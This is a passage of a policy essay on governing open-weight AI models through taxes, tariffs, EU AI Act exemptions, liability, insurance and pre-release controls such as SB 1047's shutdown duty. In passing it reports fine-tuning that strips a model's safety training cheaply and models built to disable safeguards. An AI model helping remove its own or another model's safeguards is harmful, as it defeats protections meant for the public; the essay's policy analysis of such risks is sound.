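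The compute provider, the company whose machines run the model, calculates and reports the tax. This makes sense when an AI company rents its machines, because the compute provider has its own records and no stake in the AI company's tax bill. Irwin and colleagues would give the same duties to AI companies that own their data centres, but those companies would then be checking themselves.

The compute provider has up to three ways to check the number of tokens:

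1. It compares the AI company's count with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that doesn't settle the matter, it charges for the average number of tokens that this type of model uses. Irwin and colleagues take the idea from Norway, which has used standard values of this kind to prevent tax evasion.
3. As a last resort, the AI company has to show outside auditors how the model generated its output. Companies are likely to resist this because it could expose trade secrets.

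Only the third would work today, as Irwin and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody has reliable methods for the first two. A company can divide the same text into tokens in several valid ways, or quietly substitute a cheaper model. Many models also produce reasoning that the customer never sees but may pay for.

Much of this checking seems unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the price. Under a 10 percent tax, a company that bills a customer $10,000 owes $1,000 however many tokens it supplied, and a tax office can compare invoices with bank records as it does for any sales tax. Representative Greg Casar similarly argued in The American Prospect that AI companies already track usage because they need to know what to charge their largest customers. The token count matters more when tokens have no separate price, as when a chatbot comes free with other software.

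Irwin and colleagues also compare their tax with one on floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. They concede that such a tax may be easier to audit, but object that it doesn't follow the value of the work. If a developer halves the computation needed to write a website, the compute tax halves too, although the website is worth the same. They argue that a token tax would stay constant, but this is true only of a fixed charge per token. Their own tax is a percentage of the price, so it would fall when the price fell, and competition between hosts makes price cuts especially likely for open models.

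Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot sold to businesses would be exempt. A company that replaced its call-centre staff with AI would therefore owe no token tax, which fits poorly with their purpose, since they fear job losses of this kind. Albrecht points out that exempting businesses leaves an ordinary sales tax or VAT on consumer AI services. A general VAT would cover more, because it would also tax whatever the company with the automated call centre sells to consumers.

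Some people in the industry accept a tax on use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested the US government could take 3% of the revenue from use, according to Osmonbekov. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10% tax on tokens.

### The self-hosting gap

Irwin and colleagues call self-hosting a core problem for their audits, because a company could evade the tax by running an open model internally, out of regulators' sight, instead of buying access to AI. No seller would bill for the tokens and no separate compute provider would count them, so officials would first have to find out which companies were using AI.

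Irwin and colleagues suggest three hardware remedies as questions to study. Governments could keep an international register of advanced chips. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can certify which program has run, and researchers could try to adapt it to count tokens. Chips might also carry a tracking mechanism. A register would probably cover an eight-chip server that could run K3, but it wouldn't cover the laptop that runs a 31-billion-parameter model.

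Their example of a company is also puzzling, because their tax would exempt most of what such a company does. Using AI internally to make a product counts as intermediate consumption, so the company would owe nothing even if it bought every token from OpenAI. Self-hosting avoids their tax only when the tokens go to a final consumer, which means either a private user runs the model at home or a company runs an open model inside a consumer app and doesn't charge for tokens separately.

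Casar's bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, would tax business use that Irwin and colleagues exempt. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that for open-weight models, the company deploying the model would pay the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation, adds that one of the bill's two calculations starts from the fair market value of the tokens a company processes. That could put a value on tokens nobody sold. If hosts charge $1 per million tokens, a company that processed 10 billion of its own in a month could be treated as having used $10,000 worth. At the bill's starting rate of 2%, it would owe $200.

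The hard part is proving why a company uses a model. A firm that dismisses 50 clerks and installs K3 the next day is an easy case. One that installs K3 and then leaves vacancies unfilled for two years could say it was cutting other costs, and its records of token use wouldn't settle the question. The House referred U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) to two committees when Casar introduced it on 6 August, according to the official record, and it has not become law.

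### The same million tokens bought three ways

Suppose a household uses a million tokens for its own purposes, so no business exemption applies. It can buy them from the developer of a closed model for $10 or from a host running an open model for $1. These prices are invented, but the ratio is close to the average difference on OpenRouter. The household can also run the same open model, which has 31 billion parameters, on a laptop it already owns. At ten tokens a second, this takes about 28 hours. A laptop drawing 60 watts would use about 30 cents' worth of electricity (1.7 kilowatt-hours).

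The token tax in this example is 10% of the price. The compute tax depends on the arithmetic needed to run the model. A common rule of thumb is two operations per token for each weight in use, so the open model needs about 62 quadrillion operations for a million tokens. If the closed model needs five times as many, and the government sets the rate so that the closed model's tax is $1, the open model's tax is 20 cents.

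A tax on training would fall on the developer, whether its model is open or closed. Suppose each developer owes $100 million for training its model, and the closed developer sells 100 trillion tokens over the model's life. It could recover the tax by charging $1 more per million tokens. The open developer owes the same amount, but the hosts that sell its model owe nothing, so they don't need to raise their prices.

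| Source of a million tokens | No tax | 10% token tax | Compute tax on use | Training tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | $10.00 | $11.00 | $11.00 | $11.00 |
| Open model from a host | $1.00 | $1.10 | $1.20 | $1.00 |
| Open model at home | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30, or $0.50 if the user pays | $0.30 |

The token tax raises both sellers' prices by the same proportion. The compute tax adds 20% to the host's price but only 10% to the closed developer's, because the closed developer's price includes a large charge for the model itself, to which the compute tax does not apply. The home user might also legally owe 20 cents of compute tax, but the government would have no practical way to collect it.

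The training tax gives the open model the largest advantage with users, but it may also be hardest on the open model's developer. That developer can recover the tax only through its own paid service, and other hosts can undercut its price. The table is based on the assumption that the closed developer passes on the whole tax to its customers. It may not, because the tax on a finished model doesn't change with sales, and a higher price would lose customers. Both developers might instead train fewer models.

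Under the token tax, a household that switches from the closed model to the host cuts its tax from $1 to 10 cents without using fewer tokens. Moving the work to the laptop saves only another 10 cents of tax, on top of the 70 cents it would save without the tax. A 10% tax is therefore a weak reason to self-host. A tax high enough to reduce AI use sharply would be a much stronger reason, and would also raise less money than one would expect from its rate. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* says that all the leading proposals have this conflict between slowing AI and raising revenue.

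### Data-centre revenue, electricity and chips

A government can tax data centres instead of tokens. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (August 2026) would tax the gross receipts of data-centre operators in the United States at a low single-digit rate. The operator would owe the tax whether its machines ran a closed model such as Claude or an open one such as K3, and a host that rents machines would probably pay through its rent.

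The plan includes a rule for companies that use their own data centres and so have no receipts to tax. For the largest operators, such as those with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, the government would calculate a minimum taxable amount from the cost of equipment, rent, wages and electricity, plus a profit margin. This would cover a company of that size that ran an open model for its own staff. The plan excludes small corporate IT departments that serve only their own company's workers, if the company doesn't sell AI or cloud services. For example, a hospital that runs an open model on its own server would owe nothing.

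Michel (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute objects in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent* that a tax on receipts takes the largest share of profit from businesses with thin margins. Michel considers a data centre with $220 million of revenue and $33 million of profit, a 15% margin. A 3% tax on revenue would take $6.6 million, a fifth of the profit. With a 10% margin, it would take 30%. In Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take 80% of such a company's profit, the new tax would take the rest.

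This could matter for open models, since hosts that sell the same model compete on price, which lowers their margins. But Michel's figures assume that the operator can't raise its prices. If every competitor owes the same 3%, prices should rise and customers should bear much of the cost. The objection is stronger when a foreign data centre can serve the same customers untaxed. The committee staff leave this case for further study, though for data centres in space they would have American customers withhold tax from what they pay.

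Electricity is easier to measure. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy. An eight-chip server that can hold K3 draws roughly 15 kilowatts, so a company could run dozens before reaching the threshold. Above it, the tax would add about 15 cents an hour to the cost of running a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. A tax this small would help pay for the strain on local grids but would hardly affect which models people use.

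A tax on chips comes closest to closing the self-hosting gap for large models. The buyer pays once, before using the chips, so nobody has to monitor how they are used. A 10% tax on the chips needed to run K3 would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Closed developers, hosts and self-hosting companies would all pay the same rate, but so would a university that used the same chips to forecast the weather. A country could not extend the tax to small models without taxing ordinary laptops and phones, and the tax would not cover chips that people already own or chips they rent abroad.

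### Imports, and a tariff on free weights

Many countries already require foreign companies that sell digital services to consumers to register and charge VAT, and business customers often report the tax themselves. A token tax could work the same way for a foreign developer or host. But it would depend on small foreign hosts choosing to register, and it could provoke retaliation. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs on countries with digital services taxes, which fell largely on American companies. They suggest that a group of countries could withstand such pressure better than a single country.

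Customs duties are usually a percentage of the price paid for an import. K3's weights are free to download, so a 25% tariff on Chinese AI would raise nothing from them.

The United States could charge the tariff on payments to Moonshot for subscriptions and API access. These payments are for real imports, and card companies and business accounts record them. But American customers could avoid the tariff by buying access to the same model, K3, from an American host. The tariff would shift business from Moonshot to American hosts, while the use of K3 might hardly change.

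A tariff could also apply to what American hosts pay Moonshot. K3's licence requires larger hosts to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. If that agreement gave Moonshot 10% of their sales, a 25% tariff on the payment would add 2.5 cents to the cost of a million tokens that sell for $1. Smaller hosts and companies that use K3 only internally would pay Moonshot nothing, so they would owe no tariff.

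For a broader tax, the government would have to charge American hosts on all their sales of Chinese models, which would be a domestic sales tax based on a model's origin. With a 25% tax, K3 would still cost far less than most closed models. Officials would also have to decide how much an American company must change a Chinese model before it counts as American, and the company could leave the model's origin out of its description. None of these versions of the tax would apply to a person who had already downloaded the weights.

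### Publication

A tax on publication would fall only on open models. Developers would owe it on the day they released the weights, and officials could easily detect the release because it would be public. Setting the amount would be harder, because a free release has no price. The government could base the tax on the number of parameters or the computation used in training, but both measure a model's size better than the harm it does. It could instead use its own estimate of the harm, but it would then face all the difficulties of a corrective tax.

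Charging for each download would at least tie the tax to the model's popularity. With gpt-oss-120b's 3 million monthly downloads, a 10-cent charge would raise $300,000 a month from the developer or the repository. But a host may need only one download to serve a million customers, while automated software can download the same files repeatedly for a single user. Developers could also move their files to a repository in another country.

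Moonshot could publish its next model from China without owing an American publication tax. American developers could not escape the tax so easily, but it would affect them unevenly. A $100,000 fee would probably deter a university laboratory from publishing an existing model it had fine-tuned, but would be trivial to a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training and expected publication to win it customers.

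## Exemptions, penalties and liability that depend on openness

A government can change the cost of openness without collecting a tax. Exempting open developers from documentation that closed developers must produce makes staying closed slightly more expensive. Publishing weights becomes more expensive if a developer may have to compensate people whom others harm using copies of its model. The European Union's AI Act contains an exemption for open models. Liability law also applies to AI developers, though legislators wrote most of it long before anyone published model weights.

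### What the EU exempts

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. As an indicative test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data, so even models that run on a phone can count. There are exceptions, such as models that can only transcribe speech, however much computation their training used. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

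The Act calls the company that puts a model on the market its provider. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, and neighbouring articles give providers these duties:

| Duty | Closed model | Exempt open-source model | Open-source model with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documents for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
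| A representative in the EU, if the provider is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk evaluation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The Commission says the exemption is justified because open models help research and economic growth, and because a developer who publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use has already achieved much of the transparency the documents are meant to provide. But people can learn little about the training data from published weights, so the two duties that concern the data still apply.

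To qualify, a developer must publish this information under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It need not publish the training data, so a model can be exempt without being open-source in the strict sense. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) criticised the Act's definition as ambiguous: a strict reading would exclude most open-weight models, while a loose one could let dangerous models escape scrutiny. The Commission has since interpreted the definition loosely on data but strictly on licences. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires a separate agreement once a user passes a certain size. A qualifying licence may forbid particular dangerous uses, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out certain groups.

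Kimi K3's licence would apparently fail, because larger hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

### How charging money affects the exemption

A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model. Under the European Commission's broad interpretation, charging includes making businesses pay for a model that academics use for free, requiring users to buy support, and offering the model only on a website that charges for access or shows advertisements. It also includes collecting users' personal data, unless the developer needs the data solely to keep the model secure.

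The exemption allows optional paid services, so a developer can publish weights under a permissive licence and also sell access to its own hosted copy, as DeepSeek did with R1. But it can't demand a share of what other hosts earn. The exemption rewards a developer for giving up the payments that are easiest to collect. For a popular model, those payments are probably worth far more than the cost of preparing some documents and appointing a representative, so the exemption is unlikely to change which licence a developer like Moonshot chooses. The exemption matters more to a small company or a university that never expected to charge anyone.

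### How a model loses the exemption

Under *Article 51* of the European Commission's text, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have capabilities that create systemic risk, meaning risk large enough that it could affect the whole EU market. This threshold is a hundred times the indicative one for general-purpose models. Training computation is only a rough proxy for danger, but developers can estimate it easily.

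The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer can argue that the model is less capable than the presumption implies, and the extra duties end if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models. In both cases, an open licence does not exempt the developer from the extra duties.

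K3 is very probably above the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each weight in use. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its much smaller Qwen3 models on more than twice that many tokens in 2025. If K3 is above the threshold, Moonshot would have the same duties in the EU as the developer of a closed model of that size.

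Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher figure applies, so the maximum for any company with less than €500 million in turnover is €15 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The exemption will cover fewer leading models each year unless the Commission raises the threshold, which it has the power to do. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

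The rules affect people who modify a model much less. Under the Commission's indicative test, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If they can't know or estimate that figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Fine-tuning K3 on a million tokens would use about one five-millionth of that amount.

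This spares almost every start-up and hobbyist, but it also spares people who remove safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that the most dangerous modifications need hardly any computation, and cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples and less than 20 cents of computing. The researchers did this to closed models too, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, so publishing a model's weights isn't the only way to expose it to this kind of attack.

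### A game about thresholds and penalties

The EU had to decide how open a model must be to qualify and how much a developer saves by qualifying. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies how these two choices interact. It models a game between a generalist, which has built a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which may fine-tune that model for a particular field. For example, Moonshot would be a generalist, and a start-up that makes legal software would be a specialist.

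Before the game begins, a regulator announces an openness threshold *θ* and a penalty *p*. Openness, *ω*, runs from 0 for a completely closed model to 1 for one with every component public and no restrictions on use. The generalist pays the penalty if *ω* is below *θ*. The penalty needn't be a fine. It represents the cost of complying with rules from which open models are exempt. The players then move in this order:

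1. They bargain over *δ*, the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model.
2. The generalist chooses how open to make the model, or keeps it off the market.
3. The specialist decides how much to improve the model, from its initial performance *α₀* to *α₁*.

Revenue equals the final performance, *α₁*. The payoffs are:

*Generalist = [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p (if ω < θ)*

*Specialist = [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω*

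Here *ε* measures the reputation a generalist gains from openness, and *c* is the cost of running the model. A generalist that opens its model loses some revenue and pays to document and release the model safely. In return, its reputation improves, other people pay more of the running costs, and the specialist improves the model further because improvements are cheaper when *ω* is high.

One of the paper's examples has *α₀* = 0.1, *ε* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.05. If *δ* stays at 0.97, so that the generalist would keep almost all the revenue from a closed model, its options are:

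| Penalty | Threshold | Payoff if closed | Payoff if it just meets the threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.072 | 0.058 | Closed |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.042 | 0.058 | Open to 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.042 | 0.046 | Open to 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.038 | Closed |
| 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.032 | 0.038 | Open to 0.75 |

With a threshold of 0.60, the generalist stays closed until the penalty passes about 0.035, so raising the penalty within that range only takes money from the developer. Above 0.035, the generalist opens the model and pays nothing, so raising the penalty further has no effect.

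Raising the openness threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 makes the model more open, but raising it to 0.75 leads the developer to close the model completely unless the penalty also rises. This matters to the debate over whether "open-source" should require published training data. If the exemption is worth little, a stricter definition could reduce openness because developers would find it cheaper to comply with the ordinary rules.

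The example so far fixes *δ*, but in the full game the players agree on a *δ* that depends on the regulation. Without regulation, they agree on 0.53, the model stays closed, and each gets about 0.048. With a threshold of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.05, they agree on 0.97 and the model opens. The generalist then gets 0.058 and the specialist 0.109, so the penalty makes both better off even though neither pays it. The specialist accepts a *δ* of 0.97 only because the penalty makes it credible that the generalist will open the model. Without the penalty, the generalist could close the model and keep nearly everything.

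This works only because the original model is weak and gains a lot from fine-tuning. If *α₀* were 1 and the other numbers in the table's example stayed the same, the generalist would earn 0.92 from a closed model before any penalty, and would lose money by opening it to 0.60. No penalty could make it meet that threshold, and one above 0.92 would drive it out of the market. A lower threshold could still work. Qiu and colleagues find that, when the initial model is strong, regulation can at best move money from the generalist to the specialist. They suggest scaling the penalty to the model's performance.

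The AI Act does nearly the opposite. Below 10²⁵ operations, a closed developer bears the cost of documents that an open developer doesn't have to produce, so *p* is positive but small. Above 10²⁵, open and closed developers have the same duties, so *p* is zero and the Act gives developers no reason to make the strongest models open. That is sensible if strong open models are dangerous. The game can't show whether they are, because Qiu and colleagues assume that openness and better performance are generally good and leave out safety risks.

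### Who would pay for harm done with a modified model

Suppose a developer publishes a model, a hobbyist removes its safeguards and posts the new version, and a criminal uses that version to shut down a hospital's computers. The criminal is liable but may be abroad, unidentified or unable to pay, so the hospital would look for someone else to sue.

In most legal systems, people who carelessly cause harm must pay for it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that this general duty of care also covers people who modify models, so if a hobbyist's modified model harms a hospital, the hobbyist is an obvious defendant. But the hobbyist is unlikely to have enough money to compensate the hospital, and may have posted the model under a false name. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

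The developer is a more attractive target for a lawsuit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that plaintiffs tend to sue the party with the most money, which in AI cases will often be the original model's developer, even if someone else was more to blame. The developer could reply that it never supplied the version that did the damage and isn't responsible for a criminal's independent choice. The hospital could answer that any competent developer knows how easily users remove safeguards. Judges and juries with no special expertise in AI would have to decide what a careful developer should have done.

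The EU also has a revised Product Liability Directive, under which a victim must prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. It covers software sold after 9 December 2026. A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it takes on the maker's liability, and Gomes concludes that companies deploying modified models would be liable. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which would protect hobbyists and perhaps universities. Gomes acknowledges that liability gives companies a reason to be careful but does little about non-commercial misuse.

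Businesses that run open models themselves may also have to bear losses that a supplier would otherwise cover. Providers of closed models often promise to pay some of a customer's legal costs, for instance if the model's output infringes a copyright. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* warns that a business hosting its own open-weight model may have no such protection if the output infringes a copyright, discriminates against someone or is wrong. A company that hosts open models for customers could offer this protection, but would charge for it, which would reduce the price advantage of open models.

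### Why causation is hard to prove

The hospital would have to show that the criminal used this particular model. If the criminal ran it on a private computer, no developer or host has a record of the requests. De Gregorio notes that users can also disable watermarks, the hidden signals that could link an output to a model. Unless the police seize the computer, the hospital may never learn which model the criminal used.

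It would also have to show that the attack wouldn't have happened anyway. If ten open models were equally good at hacking, each developer could say that the criminal would otherwise have used one of the other nine. Perhaps none of them would pay, even though the attack might have been impossible if none of the ten had been released. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980, when victims of a drug couldn't tell which manufacturer had made the pills their mothers took. It let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. This would be hard to copy for open models because nobody knows how much each one is used, let alone how much criminals use it.

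Weak proof reduces deterrence as well as compensation. If victims can prove their case only one time in twenty, the developer expects to pay 5% of the harm. A court could in theory correct this by multiplying damages by 20, but after a large attack the developer would probably go bankrupt before paying the full amount.

### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

Even with perfect proof, a developer can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets wants to publish a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. Extra testing and stronger safeguards would cost $2 million and halve that chance.

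The precautions cost $2 million and reduce the expected harm from $10 million to $5 million, so they are well worth buying. But the developer would pay at most $50 million after a disaster, so the precautions would reduce its expected bill only from $500,000 to $250,000. A developer would need to have at least $400 million to lose before the precautions paid for themselves.

Economists call a developer judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the damage it causes. A large company can become judgment-proof by releasing the model through a subsidiary with few assets, unless the courts hold the parent company responsible. If the possible damage is $1 trillion, almost every developer is judgment-proof. Liability still has one advantage over a tax limited to a model's sales revenue, because a court can take the developer's other assets.

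### What insurance or a deposit would change

A government could require the developer to buy $1 billion of insurance before publication. Before the insurer's costs and profit are added, the premium would be $10 million, or $5 million with the precautions. The developer would now take the precautions, because spending $2 million on them would save $5 million on the premium. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the model before anyone could copy it, which is the best time to find a fault in an open-weight model.

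An insurance requirement depends on insurers being able to estimate the risk. They have little history from which to calculate the chance of a rare disaster, and a single flaw could lead to many claims at once. If insurers refused to offer a policy, the requirement would amount to a ban on publication. If they covered only the first $1 billion of a possible $1 trillion loss, the developer would still have little financial reason to prevent the rest.

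An annual insurance policy is also unsuitable for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw the model when the policy ends. The developer would need to buy many years of cover in advance.

Insurance also doesn't solve the problem of proof. If victims can prove only one case in twenty, the insurer expects to pay $500,000, and the precautions reduce that amount by only $250,000. The developer therefore has no more reason to take them than it did without insurance.

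A deposit is simpler, because nobody has to calculate a premium. The developer pays a sum before release, victims can claim against it, and the developer gets back whatever remains after a fixed period. Courts can still award the money to victims even if the developer is foreign or goes out of business. But if the deposit were all the developer could lose, it would have to be $400 million to make the $2 million of precautions worthwhile. If money costs the developer 10% a year and the deposit earns 4%, holding the deposit for five years would cost the developer $120 million, twelve times the expected harm.

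A bank might guarantee the deposit for a fee, but it would then have to judge the risk just as an insurer would.

### Whether these duties favour large closed developers

An obvious objection is that only large companies could afford to comply. A university laboratory can't deposit $400 million, and an open developer would have to pay a premium even though it earns nothing from most copies of its model. De Gregorio makes a similar criticism of broad liability standards, such as the duty of reasonable care in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. He argues that these standards burden open developers disproportionately, because those developers can't see or control what users do, and that the standards therefore implicitly favour closed models.

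Part of that advantage may be deserved. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* accepts that a developer can always apply stronger safeguards to a closed model than to an open one. If those safeguards prevent harm, a closed developer should pay a lower premium. The advantage is harder to defend when it comes from costs unrelated to risk, such as legal and audit fees, which are a greater burden for small organisations.

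More seriously, liability ignores what users gain from publication, as does a charge that covers only the harm. In the insurance example, the lower premium and the precautions cost the developer $7 million. A developer that gains only $3 million from publishing will keep the weights private, even if users would have gained $20 million.

A government could reduce this problem by requiring insurance only for models that might do very great damage, or by subsidising premiums for the rest. De Gregorio suggests a safe harbour, which would protect developers from liability if they tested their models properly, documented them and released them responsibly. This would make a small developer's costs much more predictable. But a developer that met the conditions would have no financial reason to do more, and victims of any remaining harm would go uncompensated unless the government paid them.

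## Controls before the weights are published

Taxes, liability and insurance change what publication costs a developer, but the developer still decides whether to publish. Release restrictions give the government a part in that decision. The mildest requires the developer to tell officials what it plans to publish, and the strictest forbids publication.

### Five controls, from notice to prohibition

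| Control | What triggers it | Who decides on publication | Evidence needed | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A plan to publish a model above some threshold | Developer | A description of the model and a date | A fine for not giving notice |
| Testing and disclosure | The same | Developer | Test results | A fine for skipping tests or misreporting them |
| Staged access | The same, or a worrying test result | Developer or regulator, at each stage | Test results and a record of limited use | The model stays at its current stage |
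| Licence to publish | Any planned release in a covered class | Regulator | Proof that the risk is acceptable | The developer must fix the model and reapply, or keep the weights private |
| Prohibition | The model belongs to a forbidden class | Legislature, in advance | Proof that the model is in the class | Fines or prosecution |

From 2000, the United States required anyone who put encryption source code on the internet to email its location to the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency. Since 2021, the rule has applied only to code that uses non-standard methods. A similar email about an open-weight model would take its developer a few minutes. But unless officials had the power to delay the release, the email would only tell them when it would become impossible to recall the model.

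A testing and disclosure rule requires developers to test what their models can do and report the results. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works mainly this way. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model, and the largest developers must also explain how they assess catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require any particular test result, so a developer that reports alarming results can still publish the weights. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

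Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter rule in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The rule would cover open models because the bill's definition of deployment expressly includes releasing an open-source system. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

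An open-weight model needs a harder test than a closed one. The developer of a closed model can argue that its safeguards will stop a user who asks for help with a weapon, but users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Testers therefore need to remove them first, by fine-tuning the model to comply with every request, and then measure what it can do. A model that fails this test could still reasonably pass the one for closed models.

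Under staged access, a few people use the model first and more join as evidence accumulates. Anthony Barrett proposed a version of this in a 2024 comment to a US government inquiry. The developer would offer the model under controlled conditions and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerged over a long enough period. Moonshot AI went through a short hosted stage for commercial reasons when it sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights. A hosted trial can't test how the model could be used without its safeguards, so a later stage should give outside testers the weights themselves, on machines that prevent copying.

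A licence differs most clearly from the milder controls when officials do nothing. If the office is too busy to read the file, a developer under a notice rule with a 30-day wait can publish on day 31, while one under a licensing rule has to keep waiting. Open models typically trail closed ones by only four to eight months, so a model that spent six months in review could be obsolete by the time it was released.

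A licensing office will also refuse some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones. As an invented example, suppose 2% of the models it reviews are too dangerous to publish, and its tests catch 80% of these but also flag 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the tests would flag 16 dangerous ones and 49 harmless ones, and miss four dangerous ones. Three-quarters of the refusals would be mistakes. If the office ran a second, independent test of the same accuracy on the flagged models and refused only those that were flagged again, it would wrongly refuse only two or three, but about three more dangerous models would get through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of each mistake. If a wrongful refusal costs society $50 million and a wrongful approval costs $1 billion, the second test saves about $2.3 billion in wrongful refusals but adds about $3.2 billion of harm.

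A ban on open-weight models removes case-by-case decisions about release, though somebody still has to decide which models it covers. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement such a ban at all, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. A government could easily ban domestic developers from publishing weights, but developers in other countries could ignore the ban.

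### What the US government recommended in 2024

In October 2023, President Biden asked the Commerce Department for advice on powerful models with widely available weights. In 2024, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) compared three policies: restricting these models, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting and perhaps promoting openness.

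NTIA's first option, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, covered many of the controls above. It included bans on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive the weights, mandatory staged release, and government approval of a model's licence terms before publication. A "dual-use" model is useful for both civilian purposes and serious harm. The main argument for restrictions was that they could keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. For example, restricting models trained on biological data might make a biological weapon harder to design.

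But the evidence for this was thin in 2024. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which was worried about these models, told NTIA that it knew of no published evaluation of how much biological design tools would help someone make a weapon.

NTIA also expected restrictions to slow safety research and push investment abroad, and the restrictions would do little to reduce the risk if other countries kept publishing weights. Any size threshold would also miss some harms. People were already making sexual images of children with image generators that had far fewer than 10 billion parameters, the minimum in NTIA's definition of a dual-use model.

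NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them for the time being. The government would collect and evaluate evidence of their risks, and be ready to restrict some models if the evidence justified it. NTIA warned that this would need significant investment across many parts of government, including in experts on subjects such as biological weapons. CAISI's small budget suggests that Congress has not made that investment.

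The recommendation was reasonable when the best open models were much weaker, but it depended on officials noticing a dangerous model before its developer published it. Monitoring published models only shows which abilities are spreading and how fast, so officials have to use that information to judge which future models to examine before publication.

### SB 1047 and the shutdown duty

California's legislature chose a stricter approach in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such a harm.

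Developers would also have had to be able to shut the model down. In the bill's first version, a full shutdown covered all copies of the model and all versions derived from it. A closed model's developer could have complied by switching off its servers, but an open-weight model's developer could not have complied. If a court had read this requirement literally, the bill would in effect have banned open-weight models above the threshold.

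Legislators later limited the duty to models that the developer controls. A developer of open-weight models could then comply, but the duty achieved much less, because after a disaster the developer would switch off only its own servers and everyone else's copies would keep running.

Another part of the final bill suited open weights better. The developer would have had to consider the risk from versions that other people fine-tuned using less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the developer would have had to assess before release what the model could do without them. Open developers objected that this made them answer for strangers' actions. Supporters could reply that the bill required only reasonable care, and that nobody else would have a chance to prevent the harm.

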